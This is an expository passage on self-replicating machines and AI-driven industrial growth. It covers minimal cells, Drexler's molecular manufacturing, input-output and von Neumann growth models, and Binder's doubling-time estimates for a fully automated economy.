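Based on the growth rates in *Is faster always better?*, one common laboratory strain of *E. coli* doubles in about 55 minutes on glucose and mineral salts, while the marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* takes 21 to 25 minutes. *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems* puts the theoretical minimum for a bacterial cell on such food at about 41 minutes, because the cell has to make enough membrane. *Vibrio* is faster than that, so the limit seems to apply only to the kind of cell in the calculation. At 55 minutes per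 doubling, the descendants of a single *E. coli* would reach the mass of NASA's seed after 68 doublings, or just over two and a half days, but they would run out of food long before then.

*E. coli* comes closer to closure than any artificial replicator. From glucose and salts it makes all twenty amino acids, all its enzymes and its own ribosomes. A ribosome, the cell's counterpart of von Neumann's constructor, is a molecular machine that links amino acids into a protein in the order a gene specifies. But the cell depends on water to bring food to its surface and carry waste away, and on sugar that a plant has made.

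### Cells with fewer genes

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute tried to find out how few genes a cell can live with. They started from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite of goats and cattle that already has a small genome, and left out nearly every gene it could grow without to make JCVI-syn3.0, which appeared in 2016. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports that JCVI-syn3.0 has 473 genes, fewer base pairs than any natural cell that replicates independently, and a doubling time of two to three hours. The unreduced version doubles in one hour. JCVI-syn3.0 grew into irregular threads, so the researchers restored 19 genes to make JCVI-syn3A, which forms spheres and doubles in about two hours.

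These cells can be so simple only because their surroundings supply amino acids, fats, vitamins and the building blocks of DNA ready-made. *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells* reports that 18 percent of the JCVI-syn3.0 genome serves the cell membrane, including the channels and pumps that move molecules across it. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* notes that a different growth medium may call for a different minimal set of genes. The smallest possible cell therefore depends on what its surroundings supply, and so does the smallest industrial kit.

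The researchers also shortened the genome without fully understanding it. When they published JCVI-syn3.0, they did not know exactly what 149 of its genes did, and they could not assign 79 of those to even a broad functional category. Later work has reduced the share of genes with unknown functions to about 15 percent. The researchers synthesized the genome but had to put it into a living bacterium, because DNA does nothing without ribosomes and other machinery to read it.

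In July 2026, Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell they assembled from nonliving components. The University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* describes its genome as 90,000 base pairs on seven pieces of DNA. SpudCell feeds, grows, copies its DNA and divides. After five generations, a faster-growing variant had outcompeted the original.

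But SpudCell cannot make ribosomes, so the researchers have to keep supplying ribosomes from *E. coli* along with its food. *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) concludes that the cell is not alive by any definition. *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (Youmshajekian, 2026) reports that it falters after five rounds of division, when only about 30 percent of the cells have a complete genome. We would expect this if about a fifth of the cells with a complete genome lost part of it at each division, since 0.79⁵ ≈ 0.3.

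| Cell | Base pairs | Doubling time | What it needs ready-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 4.5 million | About 1 hour | Glucose, mineral salts |
| JCVI-syn3A | 543,000 | About 2 hours | Amino acids, fats, vitamins, building blocks of DNA |
| JCVI-syn3.0 | 531,000 | 2 to 3 hours | The same |
| SpudCell | 90,000 | Falters after 5 divisions | Ribosomes, lipids, nutrients |

*E. coli* is therefore better evidence for a small independent seed than any of the cells with smaller genomes.

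### Drexler's molecular machines

In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler began arguing that people could design machinery as small as a cell's, and he worked out the details in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. In ordinary chemistry, molecules react when they happen to collide in the right way. In **molecular manufacturing**, Drexler's proposal, a stiff arm about a hundred nanometers long would hold a reactive molecule at its tip and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, so that a bond forms only there. Vast numbers of these devices would make small parts, which larger machines would assemble.

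Advocates expect the seed to be small partly because it would need few kinds of parts. Drexler's machines would be made mostly of diamond-like carbon and a handful of other elements. Atoms of the same element are interchangeable, so two parts with the same atoms in the same places are the same size, and a molecular workshop would not need anything like Whitworth's plates to stop errors from building up. It would still have to detect misplaced atoms.

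Small machines are also fast for their size. Suppose we shrink a machine to a tenth of its length in every direction and its parts move at the same speed as before. Each movement covers a tenth of the distance and takes a tenth of the time, and each load is the same fraction of the machine's mass. The time T that a machine needs to process its own mass is therefore proportional to its length L divided by the speed v of its parts:

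T ∝ L / v.

An arm one meter long that makes one movement a second would make ten million a second if it were a hundred nanometers long.

Freitas and Merkle use Drexler's arm to argue that the trouble with chip factories, which weigh so much more than their products, does not apply at this scale. In their calculation, a chip-making machine takes 24 days to produce its own mass. The arm has about 4 million atoms in about 50 parts, so it weighs only 50 times as much as its average part. If it places a million atoms a second, it can process its own mass in

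4,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 4 seconds.

Both figures are estimates rather than measurements. The 24 days is a rough figure for existing machines and assumes unrealistically heavy chips. The 4 seconds is based on the design speed of an arm that nobody has built.

An *E. coli* ribosome adds roughly 15 to 20 amino acids a second to a growing protein, fast enough to make its own mass in protein in about 20 minutes. The whole cell takes nearly three times as long to double, because the ribosomes have to make all its other proteins too. An industry based on Drexler's hypothetical arm would likewise take longer than 4 seconds to double, since the arm would also need machinery to prepare its molecules, supply power, control its movements and keep stray molecules out.

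The need for energy would slow it further. Burning a kilogram of carbon releases about 33 megajoules, so making a kilogram of carbon parts from carbon dioxide takes at least that much. To do this in 4 seconds, a kilogram of machinery would need more than 8 megawatts, about as much power as the sunlight falling on 8,000 square meters of ground at noon. Feeding the machines an energy-rich gas such as acetylene would reduce the power they need, but another plant would have to make the acetylene.

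Even at full speed, one arm working alone would take 19 billion years to place the atoms in 12 grams of carbon, so molecular manufacturing needs some way to multiply its machines. Drexler later argued that these machines need not be free-living replicators like bacteria, because a fixed factory could make the parts for another factory.

### From copying to general manufacturing

The argument for a tiny industrial seed goes roughly like this:

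1. Cells prove that very small machines can copy themselves from simple chemicals.
2. Designed machines of a similar size could make many more kinds of product.
3. A very small kit could therefore grow into general manufacturing.

*E. coli* is enough to establish the claim about copying. Most of the dispute concerns the range of products.

Supporters reply that cells already make more than copies of themselves. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of bone, which is largely mineral. Ribosomes do not assemble the mineral, but they make the proteins that direct its formation. The supplement argues that living things set only a lower bound on what such machinery could do. An acorn may be an even better example, since a few grams of material can direct the growth of several tons of oak, although this takes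 decades and can produce only an oak.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a cage-shaped form of carbon, argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines could not work. He made two objections:

- **Fat fingers:** a chemical reaction involves about a dozen nearby atoms, and a machine that controlled them all would need more manipulators than there is room for.
- **Sticky fingers:** the manipulators are made of atoms too, so the atom they carry may stick to them instead of going where it should.

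Drexler answered that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. Bringing two molecules together in the right position is enough, because their chemistry determines how the nearby atoms rearrange. Ribosomes and other enzymes build precise structures without such fingers, so Smalley's objections cannot rule out every molecular builder.

When the two debated again in 2003, Smalley accepted the example of enzymes but argued that they work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make steel, copper, aluminum or crystals of silicon. Drexler replied that his machines would use neither enzymes nor water, and would work more like a conventional factory, with conveyors and positioning devices instead of molecules drifting through a liquid.

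This reply answers Smalley's point about materials, but it weakens the argument from cells. Existing compact replicators work in water and make a limited range of materials. More versatile ones would work without water, but nobody has built one. Cells show that molecular machinery can be precise and copy itself, but they do not show that a dry version would work, or that it would be as small once it included everything it needed.

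Experiments have since weakened the objection about sticky fingers. Researchers at IBM had already arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials in 1989, although xenon hardly bonds to anything. In 2003 a group at Osaka University used a microscope tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place by mechanical contact alone. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a small artificial molecule that travels along a track and joins three amino acids in order, taking hours for each. These devices do isolated steps of what Drexler described, far too slowly for manufacturing, and none can make any part of itself.

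### The General Dynamics study

In 2003 and 2004 NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts paid the defense company General Dynamics to study how complex a useful self-replicating machine would have to be. Tihamer Toth-Fejel led the work, with Freitas and the roboticist Matt Moses as consultants. They designed a system of small movable modules, a physical counterpart of von Neumann's grid, that would act as a limited universal constructor. Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* reproduces their conclusion that such a system could be less complex than a Pentium 4, an Intel processor of the time. They also saw no obstacle to shrinking the design to the microscale and then the nanoscale. (Drexler cofounded the Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular manufacturing.)

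The comparison suggests that people could manage the design work, since they had already designed something as complicated as a Pentium 4, which has 42 million transistors. It is little help in estimating the size of the seed, because a Pentium 4 weighs a few grams but takes an enormous factory to make, and the same could be true of a module. The design was also preliminary. The team aimed for something between trivial replication and a machine that replicates using only raw materials. They expected the latter to be extremely difficult and perhaps undesirable.

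### The gap between a cell and a steel mill

*E. coli* can replicate itself, but its capability closure does not include a lathe. No known sequence of steps leads from bacteria and sugar to steel, motors or chips. Steel melts at around 1,500 °C, while no known organism grows much above 120 °C. Some organisms make hard materials at low temperatures, such as the glass shells of algae called diatoms, but a chip requires a large, nearly perfect crystal of very pure silicon. People can rearrange cells into new shapes, as they did with xenobots, but the products are still made of cells.

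A molecular industry might not need steel. Drexler's designs would replace it with stronger, lighter carbon materials, and would use carbon-based motors and computers. Changing the parts list this way is a form of closure engineering. NASA's team did something similar when it replaced copper wire with aluminum. Such changes could make the list far shorter, but every replacement part would need its own design and a way to make it.

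A starting kit of living cells would also have to lead to machinery that works outside water. The cells would make proteins, the proteins would have to build simple tools that work in dry conditions, and those tools would have to build better ones. The lunar plans rely on the same kind of bootstrapping. A sufficiently capable designer might find a short route, and some people, including the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, think an advanced AI might take such a path. But nobody has published a complete list of the stages, so nobody can say which molecules or instruments the kit would have to contain.

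### Growth rates borrowed from biology

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI-run industry to progress from robot factories to nanotechnology. They estimate that the nanotechnology machines could eventually double in number in days or weeks. Bacteria double faster, but Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines, so they look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks.

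Davidson and Hadshar suggest two ways tiny replicators might lead to a modern economy. The replicators could have built-in instincts to stop copying themselves under certain conditions and start making more complex machines, or they could follow instructions from an AI. If an AI does the planning, the replicators may not need brains, so they could double faster than rats do. But flies and rats eat food made by other organisms, and they only make more flies and rats. Their doubling times do not include the time to build a power plant or a chip factory, which a growing industry would also need.

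*The Industrial Explosion* also estimates the doubling time from how costs in other industries have fallen as production grew. It starts with robots that double every year and increases their production a billionfold, to the most Earth could power. The doubling time falls to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. Forethought treats this as support for the biological estimate, but the three results span a factor of about ten million, so they don't support it very strongly.

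In an interview with Forethought, Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher trained as a physicist, also discusses which organisms replicate fastest and what we can learn from them. Algae and cyanobacteria are a better model for an independent industry than rats, because they live on light, air, water and minerals. The fastest of them double in a couple of hours. But unlike them, an industry would need conductors to carry electricity through cables, batteries to run heavy equipment at night and large structures to hold up buildings. Producing the materials for these would still take energy, however small the machines that made them.

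## A whole economy as a self-replicating machine

The industrial economy is an enormous system that makes its own cables, batteries and buildings. George Friedman cited it as proof that factories as a group can make more factories. Because it is already running, we can use economic data to estimate how fast it could copy itself.

Friedman (1996), in *The Space Studies Institute View on Self-Replication*, complained that many papers assume self-replication because von Neumann proved it possible, and go straight to the mathematics of exponential growth. His institute wanted a replicator that could start from minerals or pure elements. An economy can do that, so the mathematics of growth has a firmer basis for an economy than for a lunar factory that nobody has built.

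### People as part of the system

According to Freitas and Merkle, some critics objected that factories need people, so an economy would soon stop if humans did not reproduce. Freitas and Merkle reply that it doesn't matter whether people or computers are in control. They add that medicine might one day end aging, and people who never had children could then run the factories indefinitely.

This shows at most that the economy could last. It couldn't keep doubling, because a fixed number of workers can run only so many machines. An economy with human workers can copy itself only if the workers multiply too, and it takes about two decades to raise and train each one.

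Evan Malone, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, regarded technological civilizations as self-replicating systems of humans and machines. He asked whether a factory where people carry out an AI's commands is more or less self-replicating than one where people command robots. The growth rate depends less on who gives the commands than on whether the economy can manufacture whatever does the work. At present it can't, because, as Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, "you cannot manufacture new workers", however cheap machines become. He therefore asks how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work.

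### Input-output tables

Binder's method goes back to the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed **input-output tables** in the 1930s. These tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. The column for aluminum smelting might list electricity, ore and machining. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then adopted the method to study how fast industry could mobilize for war.

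The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns their answers into tables. This takes so long that the latest detailed set covers 2017. The entries are in dollars, but they are detailed enough to track the underlying tons and kilowatt-hours fairly closely.

Let x be the list of amounts that all the industries produce in a year, and let A be the table of what each industry uses up per unit of output. Then

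x = Ax + d

where d is what remains for everything else, such as food for households or new machines for factories.

Some economies could never have anything left over, because they would use up more than they made. The **Hawkins–Simon condition**, named after David Hawkins and Herbert Simon, identifies the economies that can produce any chosen d. With two goods, neither of which uses up any of itself, the condition is

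a × b < 1

where a is the amount of the first good that a unit of the second uses up, and b is the reverse.

Suppose making a ton of steel takes 0.8 tons of coal, and mining a ton of coal wears out 0.05 tons of steel. Each ton of steel made then uses up 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 tons of steel in the mines, so the economy is viable. To deliver one ton of steel to customers, it has to make 1 / (1 − 0.04), or about 1.04 tons. If mining a ton of coal wore out 1.5 tons of steel, making a ton of steel would use up 1.2 tons, and no amount of production would leave any over. Closure engineering can continue forever for a similar reason, when each part on the list adds more than one new part.

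With more goods, the condition becomes a set of similar inequalities. Watkins, in *The Hawkins-Simon Condition for the Viability of an Economy*, explains that it applies when each industry's inputs are directly proportional to its output. It also assumes that each industry makes a single product. Giorgi (2023), in *Proofs of the Hawkins-Simon Conditions and Other Related Topics*, discusses ways to extend it to industries with several products, which would suit a lunar refinery that gets both oxygen and metal from the same rock.

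A viable economy may still grow slowly. The table A shows how much steel a mine wears out in a year but not how much its elevators and drills contain, and a second mine needs its own elevators and drills.

### The von Neumann growth rate

In 1937 von Neumann, who later designed the universal constructor, worked out how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* presents his model as a list of activities, each of which takes in certain amounts of goods at the start of a period and produces goods at the end. A machine that survives the period can count as one of the outputs.

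Let A now be the table of what each activity takes in, B the table of what it yields, and x the list of levels at which the activities run. In balanced growth, every level rises by the same factor α each period. This is possible only if one period's output covers the next period's input:

xB ≥ α xA.

The **von Neumann growth rate** is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. It corresponds to the largest α for which some mix of activities produces at least α times as much of every good as it takes in. Von Neumann also proved that matching prices exist, at which any good in surplus is free and any activity that would lose money stays idle.

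His result assumes that every activity uses at least one good as an input. It also assumes that each good the economy uses is the output of at least one activity, which amounts to closure.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a machine can make two units of steel a year or, if it has steel, two new machines a year. Each new machine needs one unit of steel, and nothing wears out. If there are M machines and a fraction s of them make steel, the yearly output is

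2sM units of steel and 2(1 − s)M machines.

Steel supply matches demand when s is one half. Half the machines then make M units of steel a year, and the other half turn it into M new machines. The stock grows at 100 percent a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in ln 2 ≈ 0.7 years. A stock of 100 machines grows to about 272 in a year, rather than 200, because new machines immediately help make more.

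The table shows what happens when we change one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.69 years |
| A tenth of the machines wear out each year | 90% | 0.77 years |
| Three quarters of the machines make steel | 50% | 1.39 years |
| Each new machine takes six months to install | 70% | 0.99 years |
| Each new machine needs a chip, which takes a machine 0.1 years to make | 91% | 0.76 years |
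| Each new machine needs a chip that nobody supplies | 0 | Never |

With an installation delay of L years, the growth rate g satisfies g = e^(−gL), because the machines that start work today were built by the smaller stock of L years ago. A delay reduces growth more in a faster economy. If the machines worked twice as fast, growth would be 200 percent a year without a delay but 113 percent with a six-month delay.

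A cheap chip has little effect on growth as long as the economy can make it. If it can't, growth stops altogether, whatever the chip's price, because the economy no longer meets von Neumann's assumption that it produces every good it uses.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

In a series of essays in 2026, Binder calculated the von Neumann growth rate for the United States. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* uses the 2017 tables with 398 sectors, along with government data on how much equipment each industry owns, how fast it wears out and how intensively factories use it. The calculation finds the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies

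x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where A is again what industries use up, D is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and K is the capital they need per unit of output. Nothing goes to consumers.

Binder assumes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, replaces every worker. Physical jobs need robots, and he assumes each robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly around the clock, doing the work of about four people. At $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks.

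All jobs also need computing power. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the estimate he uses could plausibly range over four orders of magnitude. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data center, and would replace about 130 workers. Binder says it would pay for itself in about a week, though by his figures it would take two or three.

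The next table gives the results. Emergency utilization is the output that factories could sustain in a national emergency.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Current utilization, free labor | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Current utilization, robots and computing at cost | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Emergency utilization, robots and computing at cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| The same, with depletion and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
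| Every plant running 168 hours a week, with depletion and delays | 0.95 | 0.7 years |

At these prices, the cost of robots and computing has little effect on growth. If both cost ten times as much, the economy would take just over two years to double at current utilization, up from 1.2 years. That is a noticeable slowdown, although Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect the growth rate significantly.

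The economy grows so much faster than today's because it reinvests everything. At present people consume about four-fifths of what the United States produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories now would make little sense, since nobody would be available to work in them. The fastest-growing economy would mostly make machinery, metals, energy and buildings. Binder expects it would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

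### Depletion, delays and older methods

Growth on this scale would force mines to use poorer ore. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per ton over the first several doublings. This would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy.

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder expects an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants to take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs. With current technology, solar power plants alone take about 1.6 years to generate the electricity used directly and indirectly to replace them, and an economy that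 depends on them can't grow faster than they do.

Construction delays matter for the same reason as in the example. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder's summary assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. These figures seem optimistic for an economy just starting to automate, but may be reasonable for one with plenty of robot builders.

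Using existing methods better could speed up growth. Factories without people need no offices, lunches or payroll departments. An economy that doubles every year also has little use for a machine that lasts 30 years, and could build cheaper ones that wear out sooner. Older production methods would help too. Binder calculates how fast the United States economy could grow if labor were free, and that rate has more than halved since 1947 because industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery. If robot labor is cheap, a labor-intensive 1947 steel mill may be a better investment than a modern one with few workers. With such changes combined, he estimates that the economy could double in four to eight months.

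This gives some support to the idea, common in plans for lunar industry, that industry using crude methods can grow quickly. But Binder's calculation treats each year's economy as an island with its own methods, and only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it ships to the others. The older industries therefore depend on vitamin parts from a modern economy.

### Converting today's economy

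The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. The United States has more shops and houses than that mix calls for, and fewer machine-tool factories. So Binder also calculated how long it would take to change the mix, using a simpler table with 71 sectors. His model keeps consumption at its present level so that living standards don't fall.

The turnpike theorem makes the planning easier. Under the theorem, the quickest way to produce a lot of anything over a long period is to move the economy to the fastest-growing mix first and switch to the desired products near the end. NASA's Telefactors Working Group used the same strategy in 1979 for its hypothetical lunar plants, which would copy themselves for years before making any solar cells.

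Binder measures progress by energy output, since every industry needs energy and it is slow to expand.

| Scenario, without construction delays | Energy output doubles | Reaches four times | Reaches eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, current utilization | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at cost, current utilization | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Robots and computing at cost, emergency utilization | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

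With half-year delays and half of output going to investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even at emergency utilization, and the second takes another 2.3. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment for reuse saves a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and houses are of little use for building factories.

Binder also considers a simpler case in which investors build a separate, fully automated industry alongside the existing economy. If its capital is K, it grows at rate g, and investors add a fraction f of the country's output Y each year, then

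dK/dt = gK + fY.

The size of the starting investment has little effect on how long total output takes to double. Doubling takes about five years if investors put in 13 percent of national output, and about twelve if they put in 0.1 percent.

This is the closest the series comes to growth from a small start, but the new industry isn't a self-sufficient seed. Even 0.1 percent of American output is tens of billions of dollars a year, and the investors can spend it on anything the existing economy sells, including chips and bearings. The equation also assumes that the new industry already has closure, since it grows at its full rate from the first day.

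### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Davidson and Hadshar's research note for Forethought also arrives at a doubling time of about a year for robots, using current physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. The note uses two methods:

- **Factory output:** divide the value of the physical capital in manufacturing by the value that manufacturing adds each year. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of capital, so it would take about two years to produce its own value.
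- **Robot earnings:** divide the cost of a robot by the value of its work. A $100,000 robot that works day and night, and does as much as six workers on $40,000 a year, earns its cost in about five months.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust both estimates. In the factory estimate, they expect the gain from running day and night to outweigh the cost of robot labor, and they think AI management could cut the doubling time by another factor of two to four. In the robot estimate, they add the cost of building new factories, which raises the doubling time to one or two years, and then halve it because AI would replace expensive human planners. Both methods give a final doubling time of roughly a year or less.

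Davidson and Hadshar's agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method, and both calculations use data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Their robot method is more independent, but they trust it less. It also measures how quickly a robot can earn back its purchase price in an economy that already sells motors and chips, which can differ greatly from how quickly robots can make all their own parts. The note's conclusion is also vaguer, putting the initial doubling time at "a few years" rather than months or decades.

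Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, so a single product can clearly grow fast. But those industries could draw on steel, machinery and workers from the rest of the economy, which would have no spare capacity if every industry were doubling at once.

### Sector averages and the chip problem

Both estimates assume that doubling every input doubles output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces earlier forecasts of explosive growth, including one by Davidson, to a similar assumption, that output rises in proportion to capital. Proportional growth is a reasonable assumption for steel mills, since a second mill can be a copy of the first, but it is less certain for a product that depends on one supplier or a few skilled teams.

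Input-output tables would not reveal such a product. Suppose a statistician studying the steel-and-machines economy combines steel and chips into a "materials" sector, with chips making up one percent of its value. The table would show that machines need materials and that production of materials can expand. The model would predict rapid growth even if nobody could make another chip.

Binder tested whether using broader sectors changes his answer. For the United States with free labor, a table with 45 sectors gives a growth rate of 0.54, and one with 398 gives 0.61, so more detail seems to raise the estimate slightly. But this comparison tests only whether averaging distorts costs. None of the tables includes how hard it is to expand production of a particular item.

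The figures for how much capital each industry needs are also less detailed than the 398 sectors suggest. They exist for only about 70 broad groups, so Binder gives each sector its group's average. A chip factory, one of the most expensive kinds of factory, therefore gets the same ratio of capital to output as a plant that assembles electronic instruments.

A commenter on Binder's first essay thought that leading-edge chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doubling it every year with current technology could be tricky, though probably not enough to prevent fast growth. Binder replied that chips account for only a small part of the necessary capital, and that building more factories could compensate for long lead times. He was asking how fast an economy optimized for growth could expand, rather than how fast today's could. But he acknowledged that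 he hadn't studied chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector".

The commenter replied that the answer depends on whether more spending can rapidly expand a very complex industry, and that the limit might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another reader suggested in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* that the most advanced lithography machines might be hard to make in larger numbers, while older kinds of chip would be much easier.

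A part can be cheap and still stop growth, so Binder's point about the small share of capital doesn't settle the matter. His point about building more factories is stronger. The world already makes advanced chips, so nobody has to invent the process, and long lead times slow growth without ending it. The dispute is about how quickly ASML and its thousands of suppliers could expand. Older chips are good enough to control machines, but they are a poor substitute in Binder's model, where AI running in data centers replaces every worker. In his later essay on energy, he concludes that a solar grid designed for rapid copying could double within weeks, but he adds that robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to expand because their supply chains are longer.

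### Imports and full automation

The United States doesn't make everything it uses. Binder's growth rate leaves out foreign trade, and his transition model holds net exports at their present level while American factories supply all additional production. In effect, he assumes that American industry can make more of any imported good by the methods in the table. That is plausible for shoes or steel pipe, but ASML builds its most advanced lithography machines in the Netherlands, so the American table contains no complete recipe for one.

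He repeated the growth calculation for 18 industrial countries and got broadly similar results after excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures looked unreliable. This suggests the American number isn't a statistical accident. The results don't show that any of these countries could grow alone, because they all import from one another. The calculation makes most sense for the world economy, or for a group of countries that includes all the important suppliers.

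Full automation is a bigger assumption. Binder argues that a few jobs that only people can do would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other jobs could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of labor. That is a little over four doublings, so if production doubled every year, the shortage would arrive after about four or five years. This works only if the displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs, which may take the longest to learn.

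A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows such an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems fair, because Binder's calculation starts when machines can already do every necessary job. We can't use it to predict when, or whether, they will be able to.

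### Why the growth rate does not give a minimum size

Binder's equation has no scale. If some mix of industries x satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

then so does a mix a thousand or a billion times smaller, with exactly the same growth rate. The American capital stock in his model is worth about $34 trillion. A billionth of that is $34,000, slightly more than the price of one of his robots. According to the equation, $34,000 worth of equipment, spread across 398 industries in the right proportions, would also double in about a year.

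An economy can't be scaled down indefinitely, because real equipment has a smallest useful size. Nobody can build a working billionth of a blast furnace or chip factory. Suppose a chip factory costs $20 billion and the fastest-growing mix of capital has one percent in such factories. The smallest economy with that mix and one complete factory would have $2 trillion of capital. A smaller economy could run the factory below capacity, but it would have a larger share of its capital tied up in chipmaking and would grow more slowly. The factory might be far smaller if it made older chips or used a slower process.

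These figures only illustrate the problem, but they show that calculating the smallest seed would require the minimum size of every essential machine. Input-output tables record only averages for industries that are already large. Binder's growth rate is a rough estimate of how fast a complete industrial system could expand once it exists, but we can't use it to work out how much of that system a starting kit could leave out.

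## Knowledge as part of the starting kit

Binder's model replaces every worker with a robot and some computing power, and assumes that these replacements come with the knowledge needed to do the work. Input-output tables omit that knowledge because factories mostly don't buy it separately. A starting kit without people would have to include it or receive it by radio.

### Descriptions, control and know-how

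Full information closure requires a description of the product, a way to control the process, and the ability to diagnose and repair faults. A factory that makes ball bearings needs a drawing of the bearing, which a blueprint supplies, but it also needs a program that controls when the grinder starts, how fast it turns and when it stops. If the bearings start to come out slightly oval, someone has to notice, guess that a mounting has worked loose, and fix it with whatever is in the workshop.

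The biologist Sydney Brenner, whom Rocha quotes, made a similar point about DNA when he objected to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's 1944 description of chromosomes as "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". Brenner said they contain only a description of the builder's work and cannot do any of it.

**Tacit knowledge** is know-how that skilled people use but have not written down, often because they couldn't say exactly what it is. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and those that got a laser working had all been in contact with people who already had one. Freitas and Merkle say that a modern machine shop can replicate itself, but only "in the hands of competent human operators".

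Automation can greatly reduce the number of operators. Freitas describes a computer-run machining line of the 1970s that needed three operators and a supervisor per shift, where manual machining would have taken about 30. A Japanese project of the same period aimed to replace a factory of 750 workers with a crew of ten. The people who remain presumably handle problems that the program doesn't cover, so they may be the hardest to replace.

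A kit doesn't have to carry all the knowledge it needs. In what Freitas and Merkle call a broadcast architecture, replicators carry no blueprints and follow instructions sent from outside. Freitas and Merkle consider this a safety advantage, since people could stop the replicators by cutting off the instructions.

### What computer viruses prove

Freitas and Merkle argue that computer viruses prove information closure is possible, and add that describing a replicator often takes less than a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. They calculate that 364 bits are enough for a pair of Penrose's simplest blocks, which together have 26 corners with two coordinates each, at seven bits per coordinate. In 1961 the engineer Marcel Golay estimated that a machine that takes parts from bins and assembles a copy of itself would need about 1,500 bits.

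These descriptions are short because they leave out how to make the parts. The 364 bits don't cover cutting plywood, and Golay's 1,500 don't cover filling the bins. Freitas and Merkle suggest measuring this by dividing the number of bits that describe the replicator by the average number that describe one of its parts. If a robot takes 1,000 bits to describe as an arrangement of modules, and each module takes a billion because it contains a processor, the ratio is one millionth. A low ratio means most of the information needed for replication is in the surroundings.

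A computer virus is an extreme case, since it may be only a few kilobytes long but depends on a computer that people have to maintain. Viruses show that a program can direct its own copying where every instruction works as expected. Running a factory is far harder because equipment fails, as when pipes burst.

Freitas and Merkle's own warning about the fallacy of the substrate counts against the example. They cite the physicist Christoph Adami, who pointed out that the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides* contains nearly a million base pairs of information in the airways the bacterium infects, but close to none almost anywhere else, because the bacterium can't survive there.

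*E. coli* is better evidence for information closure, since it makes its own machinery and repairs its own DNA. But it never starts from DNA alone, because it inherits a working cell from its parent. Some companies pass on knowledge between factories in a similar way. Intel has built new chip plants by copying an existing one, down to the lengths of pipes, because its engineers couldn't be sure which details mattered. The method works without anyone understanding every detail, but it requires a working plant to copy.

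### A toaster from raw materials

In 1958 the economist Leonard Read argued that nobody knows how to make a pencil. He thought that even the president of the pencil company contributes only a tiny bit of the know-how (Futility Closet, *The Toaster Project*, 2025). In 2009 Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials.

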